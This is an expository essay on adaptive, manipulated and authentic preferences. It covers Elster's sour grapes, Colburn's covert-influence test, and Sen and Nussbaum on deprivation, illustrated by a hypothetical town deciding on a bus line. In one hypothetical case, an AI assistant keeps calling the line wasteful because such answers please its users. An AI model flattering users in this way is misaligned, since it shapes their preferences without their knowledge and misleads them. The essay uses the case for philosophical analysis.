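# Adaptive, manipulated and authentic preferences: philosophical tests and their use on preferences shaped by AI

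## Why preferences count, and why some are doubted

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. Economists use preferences to estimate how well people's lives are going, governments consult them when choosing between policies, and elections turn them into laws. In each case, a preference counts either as evidence of what is good for the person or as an input to a collective decision. Some preferences seem to deserve less weight than others. People who never had a chance of schooling may not want it, and people whose families raised them to serve others may ask for nothing. Someone may want a thing only because a salesman, a government or a piece of software has worked to make them want it. Philosophers call such preferences adaptive, deformed or manipulated, depending on the case, and contrast them with authentic ones. They disagree about which preferences these terms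 cover, what is wrong with those preferences, and whether anyone else may disregard them.

### What a preference is, and how others find it out

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a preference is a subjective comparative evaluation. It is subjective because it belongs to someone, so "Jill prefers tea to coffee" does not mean that tea is better. It is comparative because it ranks one thing against another, whereas a desire can have a single object. Logicians write X ≻ Y for "X is preferred to Y" and treat it as part of the meaning of "preferred" that nobody prefers X to Y and Y to X at once.

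Everyday speech uses the word more loosely, and Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, distinguishes four uses in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons* (2012). A dog that prefers ground beef to dry food enjoys it more. A politician who prefers one policy to another judges it superior, regardless of which she enjoys. A hiring rule with racial preferences favours some applicants, whether or not anyone likes or admires them more. A waiter who asks whether Jill would prefer the soup or the salad is asking which she chooses. Hausman argues that economists should use the word for a judgment, specifically a total ranking that takes into account every consideration the person thinks relevant. In that sense, someone can enjoy riding the bus and still prefer that her town not have a bus service.

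A preference compares options, so whether it has adapted depends on which options are being compared. The philosopher David Enoch, in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020), imagines a teenager whose first choice is to be a composer, her second a philosopher, and her third a lawyer. She finds out that she lacks the talent for music. If she now chooses philosophy over law, her ranking of those two has not changed; she is taking the best option left. Her preference has adapted only if she comes to rank philosophy above music even supposing she could have been a great composer. Some preferences that look distorted are therefore sensible choices among poor options, and the complaint should go to whoever set those options.

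Other people can find out what someone prefers by asking her or by watching what she chooses, but both methods have problems. People do not always answer honestly, and the wording of a question can change the answer, as Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recognising the importance of preference change*. Economists call the method based on choices revealed preference. In its simplest version, X counts as at least as good as Y for a person if she picks X from some set of options that also contains Y. But choices reflect beliefs and mistakes as well as wants. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that an observer cannot work out from behaviour both how rational someone is and what she prefers without making normative assumptions. Choices also change with the options on offer. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,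 a visitor would rather stay for tea than go home, but goes home at once if the host offers cocaine as well as tea. The method also provides no information about preferences for options that were never on offer.

A newer way to identify preferences is to have a machine estimate them. Recommender systems on shopping and music platforms infer what users like from what they have clicked, bought or played, and often from what people with similar habits or backgrounds have done. According to Franklin and colleagues, many platforms have stopped using users' own ratings as an input because they predicted behaviour less well. An AI-inferred preference is an AI system's estimate of what a person or a public wants, and it can draw on text and conversation as well as clicks. When it is based on behaviour, it has the same problems as revealed preference. The system may also partly produce the preference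 it estimates, because recommendations change what people do, and what people do changes what they like. A preference that someone has partly because of dealings with an AI system is an AI-shaped preference. A preference can be AI-inferred without being AI-shaped, and the reverse.

### Why take people's preferences as given

Economists once thought of welfare as pleasure. In the early twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could measure amounts of pleasure accurately and that social scientists should make do with rankings. Philosophers had a separate reason to stop equating welfare with pleasure. Álvaro de Vita's *Individual preferences and social justice* illustrates it with Sigmund Freud, who was in pain from cancer near the end of his life but refused painkillers because they would have dulled his thinking. A theory that equates welfare with pleasure implies that he made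 himself worse off, but it seems more natural to say that he knew what mattered to him.

The economist John Harsanyi built a moral theory on this thought in a chapter of Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). His principle of preference autonomy holds that, in deciding what is good for an individual, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences." Preference utilitarianism then holds that an action is morally good if and only if it maximises the overall satisfaction of preferences. Welfare economists have a similar rule, that one policy is better for a person than another if and only if the person would choose it over the other. Hausman (2012) quotes this rule from Gul and Pesendorfer in order to reject it.

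In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (2009), Hausman and McPherson argue that welfare cannot be the satisfaction of preferences, because people often want things for the sake of others, and false beliefs lead even self-interested people to want what is worse for them. They think economics needs only that preferences be good evidence of welfare, which they are when people are looking to their own interests and judge those interests reasonably well. Sarch replied in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2015) that someone still has to show that this evidence is reliable enough. Hausman himself accepts in *Why Satisfy Preferences?* (2012) that where preferences are not good evidence of welfare, there is little reason to satisfy them. On this view, a doubt about how a preference arose is a doubt about whether it is good evidence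 of welfare.

Another argument for taking preferences as given rests on neutrality rather than on who knows best. De Vita, who in the end rejects Harsanyi's principle, finds its appeal here. Neutrality means that public authorities should not rank citizens by the quality of their preferences. Suppose an official has one basket of goods and two equally needy people, one of whom tends to drink. The official may not pass over the drinker on the ground that temperance is a better preference than drunkenness. Voting is the plainest application. A ballot counts in full even if the voter is ill-informed or votes against her own interest, because discounting it would make her less than an equal of the other voters. But counting everyone shows people only a limited kind of respect. Sen and Williams complain that utilitarianism, which also counts everyone, treats persons much as a study of national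 petrol consumption treats individual petrol tanks.

The two arguments give different reasons for counting a preference, one as evidence of what is good for its holder and the other as a vote. A preference that is poor evidence can therefore still deserve full weight as a vote.

Both arguments largely leave out preferences that result from what people have or lack, and the doubts begin with these. Sen and Williams remark that a person under a severely oppressive regime may not have the courage to desire freedom. In the same volume, Jon Elster asks in *Sour grapes* why wants should determine what people get if people adjust their wants to what they can have, like the fox who calls the grapes he cannot reach sour. Alexandra Zinke presses the point against preference utilitarianism in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*. One can satisfy a starving man's wants by changing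 the world, giving him food, or by changing his wants, getting him to prefer death. If satisfaction is all that matters, neither way is better than the other.

Zinke then describes a machine that deletes every unsatisfied preference and installs a very strong preference for whatever is already the case. Everyone plugged into it would be as satisfied as possible, so the theory implies that everyone ought to be plugged in. Zinke accepts that changing someone's preferences can be good. A parent whose daughter dreams of pop stardom but has a terrible voice does well to interest her in something else. But Zinke thinks that separating good changes from bad ones requires something like autonomy or being the author of one's preferences, and a theory that counts only satisfaction has no natural place for either. If she is right, even a committed defender of preferences needs a view about where they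 may come from.

### Four complaints about a preference

Someone who says that a preference should not count may mean that it is irrational, that it is bad for the person who has it, that it is not really that person's own, or that it came from a wrong someone else did. People often confuse these complaints, partly because all four seem to apply to the most discussed examples. One such example is a woman in a deeply patriarchal community who starves herself so that her husband can eat more than he needs. The complaints are easier to distinguish in simpler cases, where one can apply without the others.

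Preferences are usually called irrational when they are inconsistent. A stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A will pay ten cents for each swap until her money runs out. Philosophers who follow David Hume hold that there are few other rational grounds for criticising a want. It may depend on a false belief, but a want that depends on nothing further can't be criticised as irrational. Enoch adds one more fault. If someone offers you money to believe that the number of stars is even, you have a reason to believe it but no evidence that it is true. Similarly, the would-be composer who talks herself into ranking philosophy above music, because wanting music hurts, does so for the comfort of having that preference and not for the merits of the two careers. Enoch considers this irrational in that respect, but he also thinks that it may give her a much better life and that the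 preference is no less hers.

A preference can be bad for its holder without being irrational. A woman who gives most of her savings to a cause she cares about may knowingly end up worse off without having made any mistake. Anyone who claims that a preference is bad for its holder needs a standard of welfare other than the preference itself, and needs to explain where that standard comes from.

Whether a preference is a person's own is a question about autonomy, which means governing one's life by motives and values that are one's own. Enoch's examples of people who lack autonomy are someone who stumbles into a career and a cult member who follows the leader's rules to the letter and never second-guesses them. He divides autonomy into sovereignty, which a person has over a matter if she has the last word on it, and freedom from alienation, which she has if what happens reflects her deep commitments.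 Authenticity, the part of autonomy that concerns whether a preference is really one's own, belongs with freedom from alienation. A smoker who wishes he did not want cigarettes has the last word on whether to light one, but the craving is in some sense foreign to him, even if nobody has wronged him. Some philosophers judge whether a preference is one's own by whether the person endorses it, others by how it came about.

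The complaint about wrongdoing concerns other people's conduct. In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), on the Blog of the APA, Richard Pettigrew describes a host who offers a visitor an ornament. The host always wants others to have what they want, because the host's family punished any attempt to seek something for oneself. The generosity is sincere, the host endorses it on reflection, and generosity is nothing to be ashamed of. Pettigrew thinks the visitor still does some wrong by taking the ornament. Yet background injustice does not always have this effect. Holt, another of Pettigrew's characters, never wanted children and had one only to escape social penalties and pressure from a partner. Looking after the child then changed what Holt saw in being a parent. If Holt later agrees to a second child, Pettigrew holds, the consent is fully effective, even though the history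 began with unjust pressure. Enoch argues that adaptive preferences do lose autonomy when injustice has shaped them. This links ownership to wrongdoing, but the link needs an argument, and that argument has to account for Holt's case.

Finding a fault in a preference leaves open what anyone may do about it, and different complaints invite different responses. New information may correct a preference that rests on a false belief. A wrong gives the victim a claim against the wrongdoer, which is hardly a reason to stop listening to the victim. Paternalism is overriding or discounting a person's choice or judgment for that person's own good, so it includes discounting someone's preference because satisfying it would be bad for her. Harsanyi excludes sadism and malice from the social calculation, but this is not paternalist, because he does so on behalf of the people whom the sadist would hurt.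 According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, paternalism is hard to avoid if outsiders decide which of a person's preferences are important enough to define her welfare. Enoch adds that refusing to take a woman's word about whom she wants to marry can be an attack on her sovereignty even if oppression has shaped what she wants.

### Four residents and a bus line

A hypothetical town has cut a bus line and is thinking of restoring it. An AI system reads residents' messages to estimate what they want, and it correctly infers that four of them, Ana, Ben, Carla and Dan, do not want the line back.

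Ana gave up hope of seeing the bus again and gradually came to dislike buses. Ben decided he would be happier if he stopped missing the bus, so he trained himself to enjoy cycling. Carla read the town's budget and changed her mind. Dan discussed the bus line with his AI assistant, which kept presenting the line as wasteful because such answers pleased its users.

All four now prefer the town without the bus line. Nothing they have done since the cut could reveal a difference between them, because no bus has been available. The AI system inferred all four preferences, but only Dan's was shaped by AI.

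These complaints do not easily separate the four cases. Ana's hopelessness was not evidence about buses, so her new distaste looks irrational in Enoch's sense, though it may have spared her some frustration. Ben's reason also concerned the comfort of not wanting something, but unlike Ana, he knew what he was doing. Carla responded to facts about the line. Dan may be right about the same facts, and he may hold his view as firmly as she does. Nobody set out to deceive him, so it is not obvious who wronged him, or whether anyone did. If a bus would improve all their lives, the preference is bad for each of them, including Carla.

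The town might also use the system's output in two ways: to judge whether restoring the line would benefit these people, or to count how many are for and against it. Ana's distaste could be weak evidence about whether she would benefit and still count as a full vote. Many people will feel that Carla's preference should count without reservation and that something is wrong with Dan's, but will be less sure about Ana's and Ben's. Is there a test that distinguishes these four preferences?

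## Elster: preferences distorted by what is out of reach

The best-known test is whether a preference arose because the alternatives were out of reach. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster set it out in the essay *Sour grapes*, which he expanded into a book in 1983. A utilitarian who goes by the fox's preferences would conclude that the fox loses nothing by being kept from the grapes he calls sour. But the fox is indifferent to the grapes because he was excluded from them, so his indifference cannot justify the exclusion. Elster calls the process that produces this indifference adaptive preference formation.

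### Was the Industrial Revolution a mistake?

To see what follows for utilitarianism, Elster asks whether the Industrial Revolution made people in Britain better or worse off between 1750 and 1850. Historians answer using evidence on wages, illness, deaths and employment. An assessment of welfare must also consider what people wanted, because their wants may have grown faster than their means to satisfy them.

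Elster imagines three societies. Society x is pre-industrial, y is the industrial society that replaced it, and z is a possible society in which industrialisation benefits more people, or benefits everyone more. People's wants depend on which society they live in. By pre-industrial wants, x is best. By industrial wants, z is best, y is second and x is last. Elster adds that people in x got more total satisfaction of their own wants than people in y get of theirs. He gives only these orderings, and the totals below are invented to fit them.

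| | Society x | Society y | Society z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction by pre-industrial wants | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Satisfaction by industrial wants | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Ordinal utilitarians use only rankings, so they have nothing to recommend here, because x ranks above y on the preferences people have in x and below y on the preferences people have in y. Cardinal utilitarians add up amounts of satisfaction, so they compare 10 with 6 and conclude that people should have stayed in x. Elster finds this unacceptable. People in y are frustrated because they have begun to want more, and he counts that as a gain in autonomy, which can outweigh a loss of satisfaction. If only satisfaction counted, one could solve social problems with "vast doses of tranquillisers". Elster concludes that measuring contentment is not enough and that "ethics needs history", because an instrument might give the same reading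 for a resigned person as for someone who has what she autonomously wants.

The example depends on why the workers were frustrated. Research on American soldiers had found more frustration about promotion in the services where promotion was more common. Those soldiers may have wanted promotion more, or they may have expected too much. If the industrial workers were frustrated because of false expectations, a utilitarian could dismiss their frustration as irrational. Elster replies that someone who knows her chances are modest may still be acutely dissatisfied, but he admits a gap in his argument here.

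The political philosopher Brian Barry, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books in 1983, thought the comparison was too hasty. He objected that hardly anyone was alive in both 1750 and 1850, so it is unclear whose preferences between those dates should matter. He also noticed that Elster measures satisfaction by the absence of unmet wants, whereas a utilitarian could count satisfied wants. Someone with ten wants who satisfies seven would then be better off than someone with three who satisfies them all. This makes Elster's totals less likely, but Elster's argument requires only that such a case be possible.

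### Other ways to end up wanting what one can get

A preference can fit a person's options without being sour grapes. Suppose a farm labourer who would rather stay in the country moves to the city and comes to prefer city life. If he prefers it because he has learned what it is like, his new preference deserves more weight than his old one. But he may only have got used to the city, and would get used to the country again if he went back. Elster takes reversibility as the sign of adaptation, though he knows the sign is imperfect, since some addictions are irreversible, as learning is. He also does not think people should try everything, because someone who grew up in the country and the city in alternate years would choose between them with better information but would have "less substance" as a person.

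Precommitment means deliberately restricting one's own options. Some couples, for example, marry so that neither can leave on a whim. Their preference for staying together causes the restriction, whereas the fox's preference results from one. This difference can fade if a couple comes to want to stay together only because leaving has become hard. Some people refuse to marry because they want to be certain that their love is not an adaptation to the difficulty of leaving.

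Elster also distinguishes sour grapes from manipulation, which comes from other people. Subjects who are content with little are convenient for their rulers, but they adapt because frustration is painful, not because this suits the rulers.

Sour grapes also differs from wishful thinking and from character planning, as a missed promotion shows. A man who tells himself that his superiors fear his ability is thinking wishfully, which distorts his view of the facts. If he decides that the top job is not worth having, that is sour grapes. If he instead changes how he lives so as to enjoy the leisure that his lesser job allows, that is character planning, Elster's term for deliberately reshaping one's wants to fit what is possible. Stoic and Buddhist philosophers recommend character planning, and Elster thinks it can make people happier without reducing their autonomy. In the epigraph to the *Sour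 grapes* chapter of the 1983 book, Serge-Christophe Kolm, an economist who wrote about Buddhism, remarks that the fox's conclusion would be good Buddhism if he had reached it by seeing through his desire and not by deceiving himself about the grapes.

Sour grapes and character planning also tend to have different results. Sour grapes often makes people adapt too far, so that they want less than they could have. It usually works by downgrading what is out of reach, whereas character planners try to upgrade what is within reach. In Elster's example, a man in a less than perfect marriage may dwell on the defects of the women who rejected him or cultivate the good points of the one who accepted him.

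Outsiders can seldom observe how a preference formed, so Elster looks for signs of adaptation in what people want and what they can have. If someone wants to do something, is free to do it, and knows that she is also free not to, then necessity has not shaped her want. If she wants many things that she cannot get, that is also reassuring, because her wants in general have not adapted to what she can get. More tentatively, Elster suggests that a change in the available options should never reverse a strict preference. If people rank things by ≻₁ with one set of options and by ≻₂ with another, there should be no x and y such that x ≻₁ y and y ≻₂ x. A fox who gives up on grapes should not also switch from preferring raspberries to preferring strawberries. In another of Elster's examples, someone who is free would rather be a free civilian than a prisoner in a concentration camp, and rather a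 prisoner than a guard. Once inside, he ranks being a guard first, being free second and being a prisoner last.

Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, noticed that these signs can conflict in the example of the Industrial Revolution. People in y want z, which they cannot have, so their wants look autonomous. But they rank y above x, whereas people in x ranked x above y, which is a strict reversal. Elster could reply that a reversal shows only that at least one of the two rankings was adapted, and that it may have been the older one. Mongin also objects that the example requires people in 1750 to have preferences about an industrial society that nobody had yet seen, which is harder to answer.

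### Experiments on accepting the inevitable

Psychologists have tested whether people adapt in this way. People tend to rate likely events as desirable, but this might only be because they expect what they want. To find out whether people also want what they expect, Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, surveyed 288 Democrats, Republicans and nonpartisans before the American presidential election of 2000. They varied how likely each candidate seemed to win and asked how desirable each result would be. In a second study, 203 students rated how desirable a change in tuition fees would be. The change was a large or small increase or decrease, with a low, medium or high likelihood. When people had a lot at stake, they rated both welcome and unwelcome outcomes as more desirable the likelier those outcomes seemed. The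 effect did not appear when people had little at stake.

The finding about unwelcome outcomes complicates one of Elster's contrasts. A Democrat who warms to George W. Bush as his chances improve is upgrading what she is about to get, which Elster thought typical of character planning. But survey respondents are unlikely to have planned this change. So people can upgrade the inevitable without meaning to, and an observer cannot identify character planning from the upgrading alone.

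Laurin's *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) studied real changes as they took effect. According to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, she surveyed 29 San Francisco residents the day before the city banned plastic water bottles and 50 the following week, and the later answers were more favourable to the ban. Such small samples prove little by themselves.

*People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes her study of a smoking ban in Ontario, which had a stronger design. The ban covered public parks and the patios of bars and restaurants. Participants estimated how much of their time they had spent smoking in those places. Those who answered again after the ban began gave lower estimates, while those who answered again just before it began did not, so repeating the survey is unlikely to explain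 the change. But the estimates were of past behaviour, so the change is closer to what Elster calls wishful thinking than to a change in preference. Laurin also surveyed Americans before and just after Donald Trump's inauguration, and again found more rationalisation once the expected change had happened.

People do not always adapt to restrictions. Some have what Elster calls counteradaptive preferences, like someone who prefers London when living in Paris and Paris when living in London, or who wants a fruit because it is forbidden. Two experiments in *Reactance Versus Rationalization* suggest that the response depends on whether the restriction is certain. Participants who read that a restriction was sure to come into effect viewed it more favourably than a control group did, and valued the freedom they were losing less. When the description left some doubt, participants reacted to the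 same restriction in the opposite way. This suggests that the fox stops wanting the grapes because he is certain that he cannot have them, and that he might want them more if he had some hope.

The experiments concern new policies and pending elections, so they are better evidence about how adaptation starts than about adaptation in people who have gone without something all their lives.

### What is wrong with adapting?

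Showing that people adapt their preferences to what is available does not show that they should not. Most people acquire a taste for what they can get and lose it for what they cannot, and Barry asked in the London Review of Books why anyone should call this irrational rather than "non-rational but fortunate". People in 1850 liked knick-knacks more and poaching less than people in 1750 did, and this does not look like a failure of reason. Sandven (1999), in *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality*, denies that adjusting one's desires to what is possible is incompatible with autonomy or rationality.

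Elster argues that adaptive preferences are not autonomous. His view of freedom also depends on autonomy. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin had argued that if freedom meant being able to do what one wants, a ruler could make people free by conditioning them out of their desires. Elster replies that freedom means being able to do what one autonomously wants. Under this definition, a ruler can't make people free by conditioning them, but a Stoic who has deliberately trained himself to want less can still count as free. The definition requires a criterion for autonomous wants, but Elster writes, "This I cannot provide."

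In the book, Elster compares autonomy in desires to judgment in beliefs. Good judgment means believing what the evidence supports, but desires have no clear equivalent of evidence. He settles for treating autonomy as a "mere residual", meaning whatever remains after removing the desires produced by certain bad mechanisms. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, objects that this is circular. Sour grapes belongs on the list of bad mechanisms because it undermines autonomy, but autonomy is itself defined by what is on the list. The definition therefore gives someone who considers sour grapes harmless no reason to keep it there.

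The lack of a definition weakens Elster's account most when he tries to explain why character planning is acceptable and sour grapes is not. In both cases, people's wants change because of what they believe they cannot have. Colburn finds three ways to distinguish the two in Elster's book and rejects them all.

Elster calls sour grapes a purely causal process and contrasts it with planning, in which people consciously shape their own wants. But planning also has causes, unless it is exempt from the laws of nature, and Elster doesn't argue that it is.

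Elster also writes that sour grapes happens behind a person's back, which suggests that it is a problem because it is unconscious. Colburn answers that most preferences form unconsciously, including hunger and, for most people, the wish to sleep at bedtime. If forming unconsciously were enough to make a preference suspect, these ordinary desires would also threaten autonomy.

Elster also suggests that drives produce adaptive preferences, while second-order preferences (preferences about which preferences to have or act on) produce planned ones. Colburn imagines a person who is always hungry and deliberately learns to like cheap food so she can eat more. She is plainly planning, even though hunger drives her. A second-order preference may also be sour grapes itself, as it might be for the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's obedient wife, who wishes to have only obedient desires. Elster could borrow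 Gerald Dworkin's theory of autonomy as second-order approval, but he would then have to answer the objections to it.

### Colburn's repair

Colburn keeps Elster's claim that adaptation damages autonomy, but first defines autonomy. An autonomous person decides for herself what is valuable and lives by that decision. She decides for herself only if two conditions hold.

The endorsement condition requires that a person would judge some things to be valuable if she reflected on what to pursue in life. She need not have actually reflected. Colburn describes a woman gifted in both genetics and the piano who goes into cancer research without consciously comparing the two lives. She meets the condition because she knew the alternatives and could have explained her choice if asked.

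The independence condition requires that a person's reflection is, or would be, free from anything that undermines her deciding for herself. Colburn makes this vague condition more precise with the idea of covert influence. A preference is covertly influenced when its explanation is necessarily hidden from the person who has it, because it would not explain the preference if she knew of it.

His main illustration comes from the philosopher Roger Crisp. A cinema inserts single frames advertising ice cream into a film, and at the interval the audience wants ice cream. A woman in the queue says she likes the taste, but she wants it because of the frames. If the manager told her about them, she might still want some, but the frames alone would no longer explain a preference she sincerely held. Either she would have found other reasons to eat ice cream, or she would disown the desire and experience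 it as an unwanted craving. So the technique can be public knowledge, as Crisp points out, as long as its role in explaining her preference stays hidden from her.

Ordinary advertising can work in a similar way. Crisp's example is a brand of cosmetics that sells because its advertisements connect it with an unconscious desire for adventure. An advertisement that openly told adventurous people to buy this brand would be laughable and would not work.

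Colburn thinks this undermines autonomy because the true explanation of what the person does not include their own reasons. If someone plays the harp to fulfil an old ambition, he and anyone else explaining why he plays will mention the ambition. The woman in the cinema queue will mention the taste when she explains herself, but an informed observer will not.

The fox says that the grapes are sour, but he could not sincerely keep saying so if he saw that he believed it only because he could not reach them. A person who knows why she is hungry, by contrast, can stay just as hungry. Character planners, who deliberately change their own wants, know what they are doing and why. Even one who fails and hires an expert to change her wants by covert techniques has made that decision openly. This gives Colburn the distinction between adaptive preferences and character planning that Elster lacked.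 Colburn accepts that it will not persuade people who understand autonomy differently, and he claims only that independence requires freedom from covert influence, not that such freedom is enough.

### Is all adaptation covert?

Colburn also claims that adaptive preference formation is always covert and character planning never is. The fox seems to support this, because his preference rests on a belief about the grapes that he would lose if he learned where it came from. But Elster says that the fox in the French version of the fable, who thinks the grapes are too green, has misperceived them, and he counts misperception as wishful thinking, which makes the fox an awkward example of adaptive preference formation. When adaptation changes only a taste, the taste may survive learning about it. Suppose a man loved running until his knees gave out, and over the years he lost interest without noticing.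 If a friend tells him why, he may agree with her and still not care about running. His preference adapted unconsciously, but the influence was not covert, because it still explains his preference after he learns of it.

Barry's knick-knacks are probably a case of this kind. He suspected in the London Review of Books that the fox is irrational because he deludes himself, not because he adapts his preferences. Colburn could reply that the runner's preference is not adaptive in Elster's sense. But then all adaptation is covert only because the definition excludes any adaptation that is not.

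The philosopher Luc Bovens had argued earlier, in *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992), that character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences and sour grapes does not. As Colburn reads him, people with sour grapes change how they rank particular things without rethinking what makes things of that type good. For example, a woman might lose a flat with a balcony to another buyer and decide that she never liked it, yet still look for a balcony in every other flat she visits. A character planner would have reconsidered how much balconies matter. An observer could apply this test without knowing how the preference formed, which is an advantage over Colburn's test.

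David Zimmerman objected that Bovens concentrates on the content of preferences and so misses important forms of adaptation. If the woman's disappointment put her off balconies altogether, her preferences would be coherent but still sour grapes.

Zimmerman (2003), in *Sour Grapes, Self-Abnegation and Character Building*, argues that preferences people induce in themselves can compromise their autonomy, much as preferences induced by others can. He worries about self-abnegation, in which someone with drastically reduced options knowingly sets out to eliminate the desires that make her unhappy, and he doubts that Elster can distinguish this from character planning. Colburn's covertness condition does not distinguish them either, because a prisoner who trains herself to stop wanting to leave her cell hides nothing from herself. If she would approve of the result on reflection, she seems to meet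 his endorsement condition as well. Colburn says only that character planning can support autonomy but need not. The prisoner's case seems troubling because she had so little to choose from, and neither of Colburn's conditions covers the range of options a person had.

Under Colburn's repaired version of Elster's account, Ben's and Carla's preferences about the bus line are their own. Ana's is not if she could not go on finding buses unpleasant after realizing that she had only given up hope of getting one. Dan's preference also fails Colburn's test if it depends on his not knowing why his assistant kept calling the line wasteful, though it is not sour grapes, because it did not come from the bus being out of reach.

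## Sen, Nussbaum and Khader: preferences adapted to deprivation

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied Elster's idea of adaptation to poverty and the treatment of women. Elster's fox wanted the grapes before he gave up on them, but a woman who never went to school, in a village where no girl did, may never have wanted schooling. Elster's unconscious mechanism would then have no earlier desire to remove. Sen and Nussbaum still count her as having adapted, because she grew used to going without. Elster objected that adaptation damages autonomy, whereas Sen objects that it hides deprivation from anyone who measures welfare by satisfaction.

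### What contentment can hide

In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, Sen (1987) writes that deprived people may be used to inequality, may not know that society could change, and may accept the established order as legitimate. It then makes sense for them to enjoy small mercies and want only what seems feasible, because wanting more leads to disappointment. A utilitarian who measures happiness or satisfied desire will record little deprivation, although these people are still hungry or overworked. Sen blames the measure for this error and does not call the deprived irrational.

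Sen rejects the conclusion, drawn by some writers, that the idea of personal welfare does not apply in parts of rural India because a typical woman there might find a question about her own welfare unintelligible, or answer it about her family. He argues that such attitudes can change when women enter politics or take paid work, and that while they last they help sustain an unequal division of food and medical care. Being undernourished is also bad for someone whether or not she has an opinion about it. He therefore proposes to look at a person's capabilities, meaning what she is able to do or be, such as being well nourished, reading and writing, or appearing in public without shame. He also separates well-being from agency, which covers all of a person's goals and obligations. A mother may put her family first out of duty, so her choice can show what she is committed to without showing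 whether she has enough to eat.

Sen's best-known evidence comes from the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health's 1944 survey in Singur, near Calcutta, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers (45.6 per cent, according to Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development*) rated their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5 per cent of the widows. No widow chose "indifferent", the more subjective of the two words. Yet widows in India tend to be especially deprived in health and nutrition. Sen concludes that people who quietly accept a bad fate express less dissatisfaction, and that utilitarians treat this distorted measure as authoritative.

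The gap is so large that it is hard to believe widows and widowers were describing their health by the same standard. But the percentages don't measure anyone's health independently, so the argument needs outside evidence that the widows were at least as ill as the widowers. Modern evidence is not clear-cut. Hossain, Reed and colleagues, in *Widow and Widower Mortality in India*, followed people first interviewed in 2004–5 and found that, between the ages of 25 and 59, widowhood raised the risk of death about as much for men as for women. This is weak evidence about Singur sixty years earlier, but it is a reason not to assume that widows were always the sicker group.

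The gap also doesn't show whose answers were distorted. Nussbaum notes that privileged people get used to being looked after and may feel unusually discontented when they lose the person who did it, so perhaps the widowers overstated their troubles. A widow might also have known she was ill and not told the interviewer. Nussbaum says elsewhere in the chapter that oppressed women often speak quite differently to people they trust. And if a widow sincerely thought she was healthier than she was, she had a mistaken belief about her health rather than a preference for poor health. The Singur survey is therefore better evidence against judging welfare by what people report than evidence of what the widows wanted.

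Later research has not found that poorer people generally report less illness. In 2002, Sen pointed out that, judged by self-reported illness, the Indian state of Bihar would seem healthier than Kerala, and Kerala healthier than the United States, although Bihar had poor health services. *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?* (Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues, 2009) compared groups within India, using national surveys conducted between 1995 and 2004. People with no education reported more illness than the most educated on all four measures, including sickness in the past fortnight and poor health overall. *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* (2023) found no significant difference between wealth groups in how people valued their health, and described the wider evidence as mixed.

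These results count against the claim that deprived people report less illness than others do, but deprived people may still report less illness than they have. In *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, Onur and Velamuri (2018) compared people's reports with their own diagnostic test results and found that the reports substantially understated hypertension and lung disease. However, hypertension often has no symptoms, so someone may fail to report it because she has never seen a doctor rather than because she is resigned to ill health.

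### Vasanti, Jayamma and the list of capabilities

Nussbaum looked more closely at individual lives, including those of two Indian women, Vasanti and Jayamma. Vasanti stayed for years in an abusive marriage. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot. She eventually left, and later spent much of her time helping other battered women report their cases to the police. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and gave them no chance of promotion. Her husband spent his earnings on himself, so she supported the children and also did all the housework. She did not protest against either arrangement or think anyone was wronging her.

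In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum also talked with severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government awareness programme, they had not considered themselves malnourished or their surroundings unhealthy. Afterwards they protested to the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Nussbaum distinguishes two steps in such a change: recognising that one's situation is bad, and recognising that one has a right to a better one. Jayamma and the women in Andhra Pradesh had to take both steps, whereas Vasanti already knew that her situation was bad.

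The word "preference" fits Vasanti's case awkwardly, and Nussbaum hesitates to use it. Like Enoch's would-be composer, a wife with no money and nowhere to go may only be choosing the best option she has left. The women in Andhra Pradesh are a better example of lifelong habituation, because they had known no other way to live.

Nussbaum points out against Elster that adapting is often harmless. She gave up her childhood wish to be the best opera singer in the world, just as other children give up wanting to fly like birds. Such children adjust to what is possible without planning to, as the fox does, and are probably better off for it. She argues that the women in Andhra Pradesh are different because they had not come to want things that people have a right to. Nobody has a right to be an opera star. Telling the cases apart therefore requires a theory of which goods are central, and Elster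 does not supply one.

Nussbaum's theory lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, bodily integrity, practical reason and control over one's political and material environment. In *Feminism and International Development*, the introduction to the same book, she sets a threshold for each capability and says politics should aim to bring every citizen above it. Her main answer to the charge of paternalism is that politics should give people these capabilities without requiring them to use them, so someone with plenty of food remains free to fast. A government that followed the list would open promotion at the brick kiln to Jayamma whether or not she had asked for it, but would not make her apply.

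Nussbaum places this view between two extremes. Subjective welfarism treats all existing preferences alike and would leave Jayamma's wages as they are because she accepts them. Platonism, as Nussbaum calls it, treats people's desires as irrelevant to what is good for them. Nussbaum gives desire a modest role, and it matters to her that the women in Andhra Pradesh were pleased with the changes and would not choose to go back. By Elster's sign of reversibility, this suggests that they had learned something rather than just got used to new conditions. But a government programme had also taught them what to expect, and Nussbaum reports that critics accuse feminists who do such work of brainwashing women. Few people will worry about this where the lesson was that clean water is healthier. Where people dispute what is good, though, satisfaction after such a programme could itself be an adaptation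 to the teaching.

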